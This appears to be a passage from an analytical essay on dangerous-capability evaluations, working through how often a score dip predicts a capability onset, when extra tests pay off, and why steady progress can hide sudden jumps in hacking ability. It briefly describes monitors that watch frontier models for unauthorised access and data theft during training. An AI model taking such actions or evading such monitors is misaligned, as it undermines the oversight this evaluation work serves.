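Even a real dip is weak evidence of a coming onset if onsets are rare. Suppose an evaluator tests for a dangerous ability at regular intervals, and 2% of the intervals come just before an onset. Suppose also that the score dips in 60% of those intervals and in 10% of the others. Then only about 11% of dips would come just before an onset. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a dangerous ability.

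Out of 1,000 intervals, 20 come before an onset, and 12 of these have a dip. The other 980 produce 98 dips. That makes 110 alarms, of which 12, or 11%, are right. In general, if b is the share of intervals that precede an onset, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
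|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 0.5% of intervals precede an onset, not 2% | 3% |
| 10% of intervals precede an onset | 40% |
| Hit rate of 30%, not 60% | 6% |
| Hit rate of 100% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate of 30%, not 10% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 55% |

Catching every onset would help much less than eliminating false alarms, because intervals without an onset, where false alarms can occur, are 49 times as common as intervals with one. An alarm is also more credible when there are other reasons to expect an onset, such as when a rival's model of similar size has just acquired the ability or when fine-tuning experiments predict it.

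False alarms add up across tests, as they do across checkpoints. If each of 20 independent tests has a 1% chance of a false dip in any interval, about 18% of intervals will contain at least one false dip.

An alarm that is right 11% of the time can't justify a drastic response. A developer who paused for two weeks after every alarm, as OpenAI did once in August, would be paused for 196 weeks because of the 98 false alarms. But an alarm raises the estimated chance of an onset from 2% to 11%, which may be enough to justify an extra test.

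Suppose the extra test always detects an approaching onset. After a dip, it detects an onset in 12 of 110 cases, so it is worth running if a warning is worth more than about 9 times the cost of the test. Without a dip, it detects an onset in 8 of 890 cases, so a warning has to be worth more than about 111 times the cost. If a warning is worth between about 9 and 111 times the cost, the evaluator should run the test only after a dip. If it is worth more than that, the evaluator should run the test every time, regardless of dips.

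For an ability that could cause a catastrophe, a warning is probably worth far more than the effort of running 111 automated tests. Evaluators should therefore run quick tests, such as trying several prompts, at every opportunity. A dip could be more helpful in deciding when to run a longer test. The EU code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 working days for most full evaluations, and no developer can do that at every checkpoint.

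The extra test doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it flags 80% of approaching onsets and 5% of other cases, and its errors are unrelated to the causes of the dip. It will then flag about 10 of the 12 correct alarms and 5 of the 98 false ones. About two-thirds of the alarms it flags will be correct, which makes them a much better reason to slow down.

### Would denser testing give warning?

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would happen if a trial found that AI could guide high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that tests would measure how close models were getting, so that society could respond in stages. Narayanan thought that progress is gradual by default and that researchers can make it more gradual by structuring their work properly. Cotra asked what to do if the first trial found that models already had this ability. Narayanan accepted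 that some kind of pause might then be justified, if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

The rise in hacking ability partly supports Narayanan. Scores were already rising before Mythos Preview, which gave forecasters reason to expect models that were better at hacking. But a forecaster who extended Epoch AI's trend would have expected a model this good about seven months later than it came. Testing the model more often during training might have reduced that error, since the early checkpoint was much closer to the trend.

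Measurements can be frequent if they are automated. OpenAI now watches for harmful behaviour by running detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models at every token they generate during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. The detectors pick up signs such as unauthorised access and data theft, not ability. Realistic tests of ability need more computation. Ten runs of the AI Security Institute's attack simulation can use a billion tokens, so testing 52 checkpoints this way could take 52 billion.

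More frequent tests don't help if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff noticed only when they began using a model built for long tasks, because pre-deployment tests had not covered those failures. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on what had gone wrong.

Steady progress can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, makes this point about hacking, noting that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and, like an answer graded by exact match, fails at the first mistake:

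| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

Performance never drops on the way from 3% to 52%, so an evaluator who waited for a dip would get no warning. The average number of steps completed gives some warning, because it is already substantial when complete attacks are still rare. For example, Opus 4.6 completed an average of half the steps in the institute's simulation but never finished it.

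Cotra worries most that companies will use their most capable systems internally to speed up AI research, and that outsiders will therefore see the effects late and all at once. Cotra suggested tracking how much authority companies give AI, for example to make purchases or run teams. Narayanan strongly supported this and said his views would change substantially if he saw AI take on such roles quickly.
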